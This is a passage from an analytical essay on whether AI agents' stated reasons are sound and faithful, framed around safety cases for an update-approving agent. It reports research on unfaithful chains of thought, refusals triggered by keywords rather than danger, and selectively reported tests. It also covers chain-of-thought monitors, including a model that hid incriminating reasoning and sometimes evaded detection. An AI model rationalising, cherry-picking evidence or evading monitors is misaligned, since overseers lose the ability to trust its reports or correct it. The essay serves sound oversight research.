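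The step is invalid, but the report could still be faithful if the model did rely on that step. Calling the report unfaithful requires assuming that the model would not have relied on a step this bad. Arcuschin and colleagues support this assumption by showing that the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified their own steps as clearly illogical when asked about them in a new conversation.

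A model that recognises a bad step when asked to judge it may not have noticed the problem while writing, just as people often make mistakes that they would spot in someone else's work. The recognition shows that the model could have avoided the step, but it does not prove that something else produced the answer.

The inference is stronger when the text misdescribes what the system did. The phrase "after careful examination" describes the system's process, and it is false if no examination took place, whether or not the model really generalised from one failed attempt. The example is probably unfaithful for that reason, rather than because of its logic.

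It is also stronger when a model gets better answers than its stated method would give. A model that always generalised from one failed attempt would often be wrong. If a model's invalid jumps nearly always lead to the right answer, it must have another source of information, such as a half-remembered solution or a pattern it has not written down. Arcuschin and colleagues can't show this because they discarded the wrong answers, including any that the same kind of jump had produced. They did find shortcuts on problems from the 2024 contest, which took place after the models' training data ended, so memorised solutions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

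A tester could change the problem to check whether the model really reasons from one failure to a general rule. The equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 5*c*ⁿ has a solution for every *n*, since *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 always works, but *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = 2 fails when *n* = 2. The tester can put that failed attempt into the model's chain of thought and let the model continue. If it concludes that only *n* = 1 works, it probably does reason that way. If it correctly answers that every *n* works, the fallacy probably didn't lead it to its answer in the original problem either.

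The written steps in the physics solution about the values below 14, including the mistake, lead to the answer the model gave, so the solution gives no reason to suspect a hidden cause.

### What the rates cannot show

These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies calculate them over different sets of answers, so the same model can look almost perfect in one study and poor in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to acknowledge about 75% of the cues it followed in Chen and colleagues' tests, but in another study, with extended thinking, only 0.04% of its pairs were unfaithful. The first rate covers only answers that a planted cue had changed, while the second covers all pairs, including the great majority where the model knew or worked out the answer.

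Researchers disagree about whether omissions count as unfaithfulness, which also affects the rates they report. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which a chain of thought contains no false cause but omits important parts of the decision, so a reader could not predict what the model would do. The paper treats these cases as separate from unfaithfulness in the traditional sense, so counting them as unfaithful would give a higher rate.

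Arcuschin and colleagues deliberately asked about fairly obscure people, places and works. The rates would probably be lower for familiar ones, because a bias towards yes or no can affect the answer more when the model lacks the facts. None of these studies covers a task like software review, where an agent can look things up and may have notes from colleagues in its prompt.

The rates are also hard to project onto newer models. The paired-question results above come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and *RFEval* focuses on open-weight models because testers can't reliably edit the reasoning of closed ones. Reasoning models did better on the paired questions, which suggests improvement, but some newer and stronger models did worse than their predecessors. In *RFEval*, the larger gpt-oss model scored lower than the smaller one.

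None of the studies measured validity, premise truth and faithfulness separately on the same outputs, so nobody can say how common each of the eight combinations is. Combining rates from separate studies doesn't solve this, because those rates don't show how often the failures overlap. Suppose 6% of an agent's approvals rest on unsound arguments and 10% are unfaithful. If all the unsound approvals are also unfaithful, 4% of all approvals are sound but unfaithful. If none are, the figure is 10%. To find out, the company would have to check the argument and test the cause for the same approvals.

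## Does faithfulness matter if the argument is sound?

Testing what caused an approval takes much more work than checking the argument for it, so a company could reasonably ask whether the test is worth doing. If the agent gives a sound argument that an update cannot alter user data, then the update cannot alter user data, even if the agent approved it because of the lead engineer's note.

### The case for ignoring an argument's origin

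Someone who rejects a claim merely because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a politician who supports a position on gun control only because a study showed she would lose her seat otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. It would be just as fallacious to conclude that she was right because the position had cost her campaign money.

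An argument's soundness depends only on its validity and the truth of its premises, so a mathematician can accept a machine-checked proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* contrasts arguments with testimony. A liar's testimony is weak evidence, but a liar can still give a sound argument, and a listener who can check it doesn't need to trust the liar.

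This case is convincing when the reviewer knows the argument is sound, but reviewers often don't know that. Klement describes a mathematician who has just finished an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether it can be right. He reassures himself that he rarely makes mistakes in proofs, which is reasoning about the proof's origin. If he remembers that he wrote the proof under great stress or pressure to publish, he has less reason to trust it.

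*Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a post on the Blog of the APA, makes a similar point about religion. The psychological origins of belief in God would be irrelevant if there were incontrovertible direct evidence that God exists, but according to the post, there is none. A reviewer who has checked only half of the agent's premises is also relying partly on the agent, so what caused the approval matters.

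Even so, an approval's bad origin usually shows only that the approval is worthless as evidence, not that the update is harmful. Klement distinguishes unreliable ways of forming beliefs from anti-reliable ones, which produce mostly false beliefs. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable but still right about half the time. Suppose 90% of updates are harmless, and the lead engineer's notes are equally common on harmless and harmful ones. If the agent approves every update that has a note, 90% of the updates it approves will be harmless, the same share as if nobody had reviewed them.

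### Reasons for a refusal

When an agent states why it did something, a reviewer has to consider whether that reason actually caused the action. Suppose a user asks an agent to "kill the database while the backup is running", which would ruin the backup. The agent declines and writes, "I refused because the request was dangerous."

"The request was dangerous" is a claim about the world, and an engineer can check it by finding out how the backups work. The agent also claimed that the danger caused its refusal. That claim is about the agent itself and is true only if the stated reason is faithful, which evidence about the backups can't settle.

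The request may have been dangerous even if the word "kill" triggered the refusal. The agent would refuse the original request whether it was reacting to the danger or to the word, so a tester has to vary the two separately.

| Request | Dangerous? | If danger causes refusals | If the word "kill" causes refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill the database while the backup is running" | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
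| "Stop the database while the backup is running" | Yes | Refuses | Complies |
| "Kill the frozen print job" | No | Complies | Refuses |
| "Stop the frozen print job" | No | Complies | Complies |

An agent that reacts to the word would refuse to cancel the print job, which would annoy users. More seriously, it would obey a request to "stop" the database, which would ruin the backup.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how safety training affects false refusals, tests models on harmful requests and on "pseudo-harmful" ones, which look harmful but aren't. Its human evaluators had to count a response as a refusal if it appeared helpful but withheld the core information. Likewise, a tester who asks an agent to cancel a print job should check that the job was cancelled, because the agent can refuse while replying politely.

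The agent might also refuse a harmless request because it believes the request is dangerous. Its explanation, "I refused because I judged the request dangerous", would then be true, although the judgement was wrong.

Models often give reasons when they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested models on requests in categories such as violent crime, and the models replied without complying in 77% of cases. Of these replies, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited a policy, 1% cited an inability to help, and 23% gave no reason. The stated reasons may differ from what made the models refuse, but a refusal that gives no reason can't misreport its cause.

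In another 2% of cases, an error message indicated that a safety filter had blocked the request, so the model wrote no reply. If a product had its language model explain such a block to the user, the model would be giving reasons for what a different program had done. Its explanation might be a good argument against answering, but it would be faithful only if it matched what had triggered the filter.

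### When the agent chooses the evidence

The origin of a non-deductive argument can also affect how strongly it supports a claim about the world. Such an argument can't be sound in the strict sense, but its premises can be true and seem to support its conclusion strongly.

Suppose the agent writes, "Tests A, B and C passed, so this update is probably safe." Assume that a safe update passes every test, while an unsafe one passes each test with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If the company chose these three tests in advance, a safe update would pass all of them with probability 1 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so the evidence favours safety by 1 ÷ 0.125, or 8 to 1.

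Now suppose the agent ran ten tests and reported three that passed. An unsafe update would fail to supply three passes only if it passed none, one or two of the ten. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of passes and failures, and 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of them have fewer than three passes. The probability of at least three is therefore:

1 − 56 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.945

A safe update would always produce three passes, so the ratio is now 1 ÷ 0.945, or about 1.06 to 1. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the agent runs more tests.

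| Tests run | Chance that an unsafe update supplies three passes | Evidence for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 8 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.773 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 1.06 to 1 |

If 20% of updates are unsafe to begin with, three passes reduce the risk to about 3% when the tests were chosen in advance, but only to about 19% when the passes were selected from ten tests. The agent writes the same sentence in both cases, and every premise it states is true.

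The calculation assumes that the agent reports exactly three passes whenever it has at least three. If it would instead have reported all ten passes when it had them, a report of only three means that at least one test failed. Safe updates never fail a test in this example, so the update would certainly be unsafe. The reader therefore needs to know how many tests the agent ran and how it chose what to report.

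Deductive arguments don't have this weakness, because further information can't make a valid argument invalid. If an agent tries a thousand proofs and presents the only one that works, the 999 failures don't weaken that proof.

Selection can still mislead a reviewer who can make mistakes when checking a deductive argument. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 10% of invalid arguments, and the agent can submit up to ten attempts. If all ten are invalid and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A reviewer who sees only the attempt that passed would think the risk of error was much smaller.

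Rationalisation makes this kind of selection more likely, because an agent that has already decided to approve an update only needs evidence in favour. But a faithful agent can be selective too. It might approve any update that passes three tests, ignore the failures and accurately report that it decided this way. The company can solve the problem by choosing the tests in advance or reading the complete test log. Once the company has all the results, the agent's motive doesn't change how strongly they support the conclusion.

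### Predicting the next decision

A sound argument about one update doesn't establish anything about the next one. Companies also read justifications to learn how an agent decides, perhaps so they can check a few approvals closely and trust the rest. If the agent's stated reasons didn't produce this approval, they give the company no basis for expecting the agent to follow them in its next decision.

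*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured how much explanations help with such predictions. Its researchers gave 18 models short cases, such as a description of a heart patient, and asked each model for one of two answers and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, usually one that differed in one or two features. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The study calculates the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

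normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.33, meaning the explanation removed a third of the errors. The actual gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

Explanations written by an outside model that had given the same answer were less helpful than the first model's own, even when the outside model was stronger. A strong outside model can write a good argument for an answer, but it has no direct access to what led the first model to that answer. The result suggests that models' own explanations contain some information about how they decide, in addition to good arguments for their answers.

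Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures" when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

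The principle is a respectable reason for continuing straight, so someone judging only the first answer might find nothing wrong with the justification, but they would have been wrong about the second answer if they had used the principle to predict it.

The study concludes that the models mostly had trouble putting the most relevant considerations into words, so the misleading explanations need not mean that the models were hiding a bias. When they predicted people's incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading if the person's education changed between the two cases, and about 1.25 times as likely if the occupation changed. Changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference.

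Even a faithful reason may not apply far beyond the case it explains. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explanation of one decision is little evidence of whether a system is trustworthy overall, and they borrow an example from Miller to show why simple explanations can fail. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings may conclude it is a bee. If it turns out to have three wings, they will probably think it is a bee that has lost one, but if it has two, they may decide it is a fly. Someone can be given "it has four wings" as a genuine reason and still not know which changes would alter the conclusion.

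### How courts treat stated reasons

Courts face a related question when a public body gives a bad reason for a decision that a better reason might support. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan that let other preferred shareholders convert their shares into stock in the new company, but required the managers to surrender theirs for what they had paid plus 4% interest. The Commission accepted that the managers had acted honestly and paid a fair price, but ruled that principles from earlier court decisions forbade the purchases.

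The Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid them. The Commission then defended its order by citing its experience with reorganisations. The Court rejected this defence because a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the record shows the agency relied on. The Commission might have justified the order on other grounds, but it had not done so when it made the order.

The Commission took no new evidence when the case came back to it, and it reaffirmed its order in February 1945, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. Casebriefs' *SEC v. Chenery Corp*, a study guide, explains that the Commission had now re-examined the matter under the law on holding companies. The appeals court ruled against the Commission, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1947.

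The *Chenery* rule prevents an agency from winning with a reason it first thought of in court. It doesn't establish whether the recorded grounds were the officials' real reasons. The Commission may have changed its mind about why the order was right, or it may have composed new reasons for an outcome it already wanted. A test based only on the record can't distinguish these possibilities.

American courts don't apply this rule to every public decision. The Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds that Congress never stated, as *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out. An appeals court can also affirm a correct judgment that a lower court reached for a wrong reason, because sending the case back would usually waste time. In *Chenery*, the Court explained that agencies are different because Congress has entrusted some policy judgements to them alone, so a court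 can't make those judgements for them.

The same distinction could apply inside a company. An engineer who has the authority to approve an update can rely on her own sound argument for it and ignore the agent's reasons. But if the company has left the decision to the agent and asked her only to review how the agent made it, she needs the agent's actual reasons, even if her own argument is better.

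European law comes closer to requiring faithfulness for some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The information the assessment firm gave her, however, indicated that her credit was very good. The Austrian court handling her case therefore had reason to think that the firm had not described the process that led to the refusal.

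The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. Plausible reasons for refusing credit would not be enough if the assessment had not used them. Neither a complex formula, which she could not be expected to understand, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must let her understand which of her data the firm used and how.

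The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the firm might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for two more years. An auditor with access to the system could change that entry and run the assessment again, which is the kind of intervention researchers use to test faithfulness.

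The Austrian court had asked whether the woman must receive enough information to verify for herself that the decision was based on what the firm told her. The Court of Justice answered this question together with others and did not set out such a requirement. If a firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. The Court of Justice did not explain how the regulator or court should test whether the explanation is accurate.

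A faithful explanation also doesn't make the credit decision a good one, since a firm could comply by accurately describing a foolish scoring rule. This right exists mainly to help people challenge such decisions, and an accurate description of the rule would give them something to challenge.

### Are good public reasons enough?

One can argue that accountability requires only good public reasons. People can examine and debate the reasons an official publishes, but they can rarely prove what the official was thinking. A duty to give good reasons also limits what an official with bad motives can do, because some decisions have no good reasons in their favour.

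In his *Chenery* dissent, Justice Hugo Black argued that the Commission had already given convincing reasons, and that the majority was merely making it "use more words". The outcome lends him some support, since the Commission later gave different reasons for the same result and won.

The argument also applies to the agent that reviews updates. If the company reliably blocks every approved update that lacks a sound argument for its safety, the lead engineer's notes can do little more than speed up safe updates. The company can then protect its users' data without knowing why the agent approved any of them.

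But good reasons for each decision don't ensure that the agent treats people equally. Suppose the company's rules allow the agent to reject an update that has no documentation, but don't require it to. The agent rejects undocumented updates from one team and approves them from another. Each rejection comes with a sound argument that the rules permit it, and each approval with a sound argument that the update is safe. A reviewer who reads these decisions one at a time will find nothing wrong, even though the agent's choice depends on which team wrote the update. To discover this, the reviewer has to compare decisions across teams or resubmit the same update under the other team's name.

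Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) raise a different objection in *The Case Against Explainability*. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve decisions, to help people challenge them, to respect human agency, and to strengthen the decision maker's authority. They argue that reasons serve these purposes largely through their effect on human decision makers, who worry about their reputations and take more care when they know they must justify themselves. They think the explanations an AI system gives to the people it affects serve the first three purposes poorly but the fourth very well. They consider this dangerous because an explanation that makes a decision seem legitimate can also manipulate people into accepting it.

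Their objection is strongest when a system composes its explanation after the decision. A chain of thought written beforehand can influence the answer, and a company that blocks unsound arguments restricts what the agent can do even if the agent doesn't care about its reputation. But this restriction only works if someone checks the arguments. If affected people receive a convincing explanation and have no practical way to examine or challenge it, the explanation may make them more willing to accept the decision without improving the decision.

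## What does each kind of failure imply for a safety claim?

The company needs a good argument about a single update to release it, but to let the agent approve logging updates with nobody checking its decisions, it has to show that the whole arrangement is safe enough. A safety case does this by arguing from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments, so a safety case also has to withstand criticism.

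### Where the agent's reasons enter

A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones and gives an argument and evidence for each. The company's main claim might be that user data will be safe enough if the agent approves logging updates without human review. Three smaller claims could support it:

1. An update that changes only the logging module cannot alter user data.
2. The agent approves an update only if it changes nothing outside the logging module.
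3. If the agent approves any other update, a program that monitors its reasoning will catch the mistake before release.

If the first two claims are true, no update the agent approves can alter user data. The third covers any cases where the second fails. Evidence for the first would come from the software's permissions, for the second from test runs, and for the third from measurements of how often the monitor catches such mistakes.

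The agent's own justification can serve in this structure as an argument or as evidence. When the agent explains why a logging update cannot alter user data, it gives an argument for a claim about the world, which an engineer can check against the code. When the company cites the same explanation to show that the agent decides by looking at which modules changed, it uses the explanation as evidence for the second claim, which is about the system. The explanation is good evidence only if it is faithful.

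AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases for training as well as for finished products. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, another member of the team must write a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model inside or outside the company. The safety of deployment therefore has to be argued separately.

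The claims in a safety case often depend on one another. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four claims that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI. They concern subversion, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
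- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim relies partly on the fourth. If nobody could detect the reasoning behind an attempt, detecting no attempts would be weak evidence that there were none, unless the actions themselves would reveal the attempt.

### When the conclusion does not follow

Suppose the company defends its second claim by arguing, "In 500 tests, the agent approved every update that changed only the logging module. So it approves only such updates." The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow, because all 500 tests used logging updates. The agent might reject every update to the accounts module, or it might approve everything.

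The failure leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't refute it. In a safety case, the company has to show that the agent is safe, so an unsupported claim is reason enough to keep a human reviewer. But nothing yet shows that the agent is at fault, so the company should run more tests before replacing it. The obvious next test is to give the agent updates that touch other modules.

The 500 tests still support the more modest claim that the agent rarely delays harmless logging updates. Similarly, a non-deductive argument that is too weak to support one claim can still support a more modest one. Twenty successful tests may justify a trial on a copy of the database, even if they don't justify giving the agent access to the real one.

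### When a premise is false

A false premise removes support from every claim that rests on it, and one premise may support several claims that look independent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection that reduce dependence on any single safeguard. If the layers share a false premise, they give less protection than they appear to.

Suppose the agent approves 5% of harmful updates and the monitor misses 10% of harmful updates. If their mistakes are independent, both fail on 0.5% of harmful updates. But suppose both rely on the developer's list of changed files, and for 3% of harmful updates the list omits the harmful file, so neither can notice the problem. Then 3% plus 0.5% of the remaining 97% get through, or about 3.5% in total, which is about seven times the original estimate.

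The company therefore has to correct the false premise in the argument where somebody found it, then find and recheck every other argument that uses it. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines say that a new finding that might invalidate a safety case, such as a security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause all the affected training runs.

A false premise doesn't make the inference invalid, and the conclusion may still be true for another reason. If the agent reported its reasons faithfully, the company knows how the error entered its decisions and can look for earlier approvals that relied on the same premise. But the company may have trouble noticing the error. Wang and colleagues warn that the structured, coherent writing of reasoning models can make false content look more credible.

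### When the reasons did not cause the output

Unfaithfulness removes support for claims about how a system decides and what it will do next. It also undermines any oversight that accepts the system's stated reasons without checking them. Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign. If the car's chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead", engineers may look for a fault in detection when the fault is in classification.

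A claim about the world still holds if someone has verified it independently, even if the model's explanation is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medical knowledge. The explanation can still help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis, but they warn that it can also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. Confirming this diagnosis gives the doctor no reason to assume that the model will apply textbook knowledge to the next patient.

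Training the agent to write more convincing reasons would not repair the second claim. The company could instead test the agent's decisions directly, with and without notes from colleagues, and base the claim on those results. It could also enforce the rule outside the agent, with a short program that blocks any update containing a file from another module. The claim would then depend on the program, which an engineer can read.

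According to 卜, OpenAI asks researchers in its guidelines to investigate serious incidents with targeted ablations, which remove one suspected factor at a time, or with resampling. A model's own account of why it misbehaved may help researchers choose what to test, but they still need to run the test.

The table sets out the consequences of each failure and what the company may claim if the justification passes the check.

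| Failure | What is lost | What survives | Repair | What passing the check supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion does not follow | Support for the conclusion and for claims that need it | The premises; the conclusion may be true | Establish the missing premise or claim less | If the premises are true, so is the conclusion |
| The premises give too little support | Confidence in a claim this strong | A weaker claim | Gather more, or better chosen, evidence | The conclusion is likely to the degree the evidence shows |
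| A premise is false | Support for every claim that rests on it | The inference; claims with separate support | Correct it and rework every argument that uses it | These facts are true and, if the argument is also valid, so is its conclusion |
| The stated reasons did not cause the output | Claims about how the system decides and what it will do next | Independently verified claims about the world | Test the behaviour directly or enforce the rule outside the model | The system used these reasons here and may use them in similar cases |

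### What Barez and colleagues think each failure leaves

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Causal relevance: each step matters to the answer. If the model would give the same answer with a step replaced by its opposite, that step fails.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the reasoning, not on some ulterior factor.
- Completeness: the reasoning discloses every critical cause.
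- Soundness: the reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

The first three conditions concern what caused the answer, and the fourth concerns the quality of the argument. Barez and colleagues say all four are necessary, though they allow that a model can faithfully report bad reasoning. A company that required soundness in its safety case would label such a report unfaithful and conclude that it doesn't know how the agent decides, even though it could learn from the report which updates the agent will get wrong.

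The reason given for including soundness is that people sometimes want a model whose decision process is sound and understandable. That is a sensible goal for the model, but it doesn't affect whether the model's report is accurate.

They also list three kinds of failure and what each one still allows a reader to conclude.

| Failure | Conditions it violates | What the chain of thought is still good for |
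|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation, in which a cue determines the answer and the text argues for it | Dependence, relevance, completeness | It actively misleads readers about the decision process |
| Silent error correction, in which the model writes a mistake but doesn't use it | Relevance, completeness, soundness | Partially useful, since the answer is correct but the written route may be wrong |
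| Latent shortcut, in which the model uses a memorised pattern or another unwritten route | Completeness | Useful if validated, since the text leaves something out but isn't false |

The first entry is correct for claims about the system. But an argument that misleads readers about the model's decision may still be a sound argument about the world, as in the medical example.

In the second entry, the reader has to find out separately whether "the answer is correct". A chain of thought with a silent correction looks much like one in which the model made a mistake and then guessed. A reader who doesn't know the right answer can conclude only that the written steps don't account for the model's answer.

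The third entry fits some of their evidence badly. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59. Its explanation left out the lookup table and described a carrying procedure that did not appear in the tracing, so it was false as well as incomplete. A company that treated it as only incomplete would believe the model uses the carrying method taught in school.

### How often researchers rely on chains of thought

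Barez and colleagues wanted to know how many researchers build on chains of thought without testing whether they are faithful. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, of at least eight pages that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract. They then used GPT-4o to classify each paper, based on excerpts, into one of five levels, from making no claim about interpretability to relying on the chain of thought for safety.

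The main method in 18.6% of the papers used the chain of thought as an account of the model's internal computation, for instance to diagnose errors. Another 3.1% relied on it for safety purposes, such as human oversight, or to argue that a system was safe enough to deploy. According to Barez and colleagues, the central claims of these two groups, 21.7% of the papers, would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. A further 15.2% presented the chain of thought to readers as an explanation but did not build on it.

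The rates were higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37), and close to the average in law and finance (3 of 13). These figures for individual fields are rough estimates at best, because the samples are small and the results have changed between versions of the study. The earlier version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 of 1,000 papers, including 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. The share for autonomous systems has since fallen from 63% to 38%.

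The count measures how often published arguments depend on a premise about faithfulness. It doesn't show that the premise is false in the 217 papers, or that their conclusions are wrong. It covers only research papers, so it doesn't estimate how many companies rely on chains of thought to approve real systems. For the 31 papers in the safety group, the way to repair the argument is to test faithfulness on the task at hand, or to find evidence that doesn't depend on faithfulness.

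### Can unfaithful reasoning still reveal a problem?

The company's third claim, that a monitor will catch bad approvals, depends on the agent's monitorability and doesn't require a complete and accurate account of its reasons. Barez and colleagues agree that monitoring can work without such an account, provided the model writes down some sign of what it intends. They also accept Zaman and Srivastava's warning that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous.

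The most detailed evidence for this kind of monitoring comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. The problems required whole-number answers because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer. In a separate check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet retried 52 multiple-choice questions it had got wrong and answered 16 correctly without a clue.

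The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that the models could solve only by writing out their reasoning. METR examined 21,272 responses involving clues that needed written reasoning and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This result uses a relaxed standard of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In METR's example, the chain of thought claims the model learned in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes the relaxed standard because it shows the calculation. It isn't faithful, because it gives a false source for the calculation, but a reader can see that something odd is going on. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, even complex clues did not produce reliable faithfulness.

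METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the prompt, and had it judge whether the model had used a clue. o3 flagged 99.3% of the responses that had used one and passed 96.2% of those that had not. When the clue was so simple that the model did not need to write anything down to use it, o3 still flagged about 99% of the responses that had used it.

At these rates, the company's review process would miss very few cases but raise many false alarms. Suppose a note improperly influences one approval in 1,000. Out of 100,000 approvals, the monitor would flag about 99 of the 100 influenced ones, along with about 3,800 of the others, so only about one alarm in 39 would be correct. On average, fewer than one influenced approval would get through, but someone would have to read almost 3,900 alarms to catch the rest.

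The company can't assume that its own monitor would do as well. METR tested clue use on problems too hard for the model and compared them with problems it could sometimes solve, so o3 may have picked up on other differences between the two groups. The prompts were also unnatural and probably made detection easier. METR expects monitoring to work best for complex behaviour and warns that a simple influence, such as an applicant's protected characteristics when a model reviews a CV, may not appear in the text. A note that the lead engineer wants the release today is that kind of influence, since the agent can act on it without any calculation.

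A faithful chain of thought can also omit something an overseer wants to know. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of all cases, and that many models did not mention the cue when this happened. The paper calls this omission hidden unfaithfulness. But a cue that left the answer unchanged was not a decisive cause, so omitting it doesn't make the stated reasons unfaithful, though it does make the text less useful for monitoring. If someone had put "approve this whatever it contains" into the agent's prompt, the company would want to know even if the agent had ignored the instruction.

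Monitorability can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's documentation calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

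OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Such a comparison is hard to interpret when monitorability has fallen. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 1% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of these cases, which gives a flag rate of 0.9%. A new model with a flag rate of 0.45% might misbehave half as often, or it might misbehave as often as Sol while the monitor catches only 45% of cases. If the system that raised the flags read the chain of thought, OpenAI would need to know the monitor's detection rate for Astra on these tasks to distinguish less misbehaviour from weaker detection. OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also favoured Astra, which makes less misbehaviour more plausible, but the flags alone don't establish it.

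OpenAI describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection behind alignment, and concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Its training guidelines also keep automatic graders from seeing the model's reasoning, to help preserve that reasoning as a source of information. The Indian Express lists this among the proposed safeguards. By December, OpenAI was proposing that the criteria for letting models pass a first capability threshold focus on monitorability, which it had found harder to maintain as capabilities grew (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes the proposal).

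To support the third claim, the company therefore has to measure the detection rate on its own agent, for the mistakes it is worried about. If the supplier replaces the model behind the agent, the company has to measure the rate again.

### Auditing the logging update

The company can now audit the agent's original justification: "The update changes only the logging module. An update that changes only the logging module cannot alter user data. So this update cannot alter user data." The results below are invented, but a real company could run each check.

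The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is valid.

An engineer checks the first premise by listing the changed files from the update itself. There are nine, all in the logging module, so the premise is true. To check the second, she looks up the module's permissions and finds that it cannot write to user accounts. She also looks for other programs that read the log and finds one that runs every night and closes any account with no recorded login for two years. If an update stopped the log from recording logins, that program could close active accounts, so the second premise is false.

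The agent's argument is unsound, but this update changes only the wording of error messages. The engineer confirms that the log records logins exactly as before and that nothing else connects the log to user data. She can write a better argument: "This update changes only the logging module. Such an update can alter user data only by changing the login records. This one does not change them, so it cannot alter user data."

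Testers run the agent 100 times on each of several versions of the prompt to find out what caused the approval. The original prompt included a note that the lead engineer wanted the release today, so they try each version with and without the note.

| Version | Approvals without the note | Approvals with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Original update | 96 | 97 |
| Original update, with a statement that the logging module can write to user accounts | 9 | 12 |
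| Update that also changes an accounts file | 4 | 31 |

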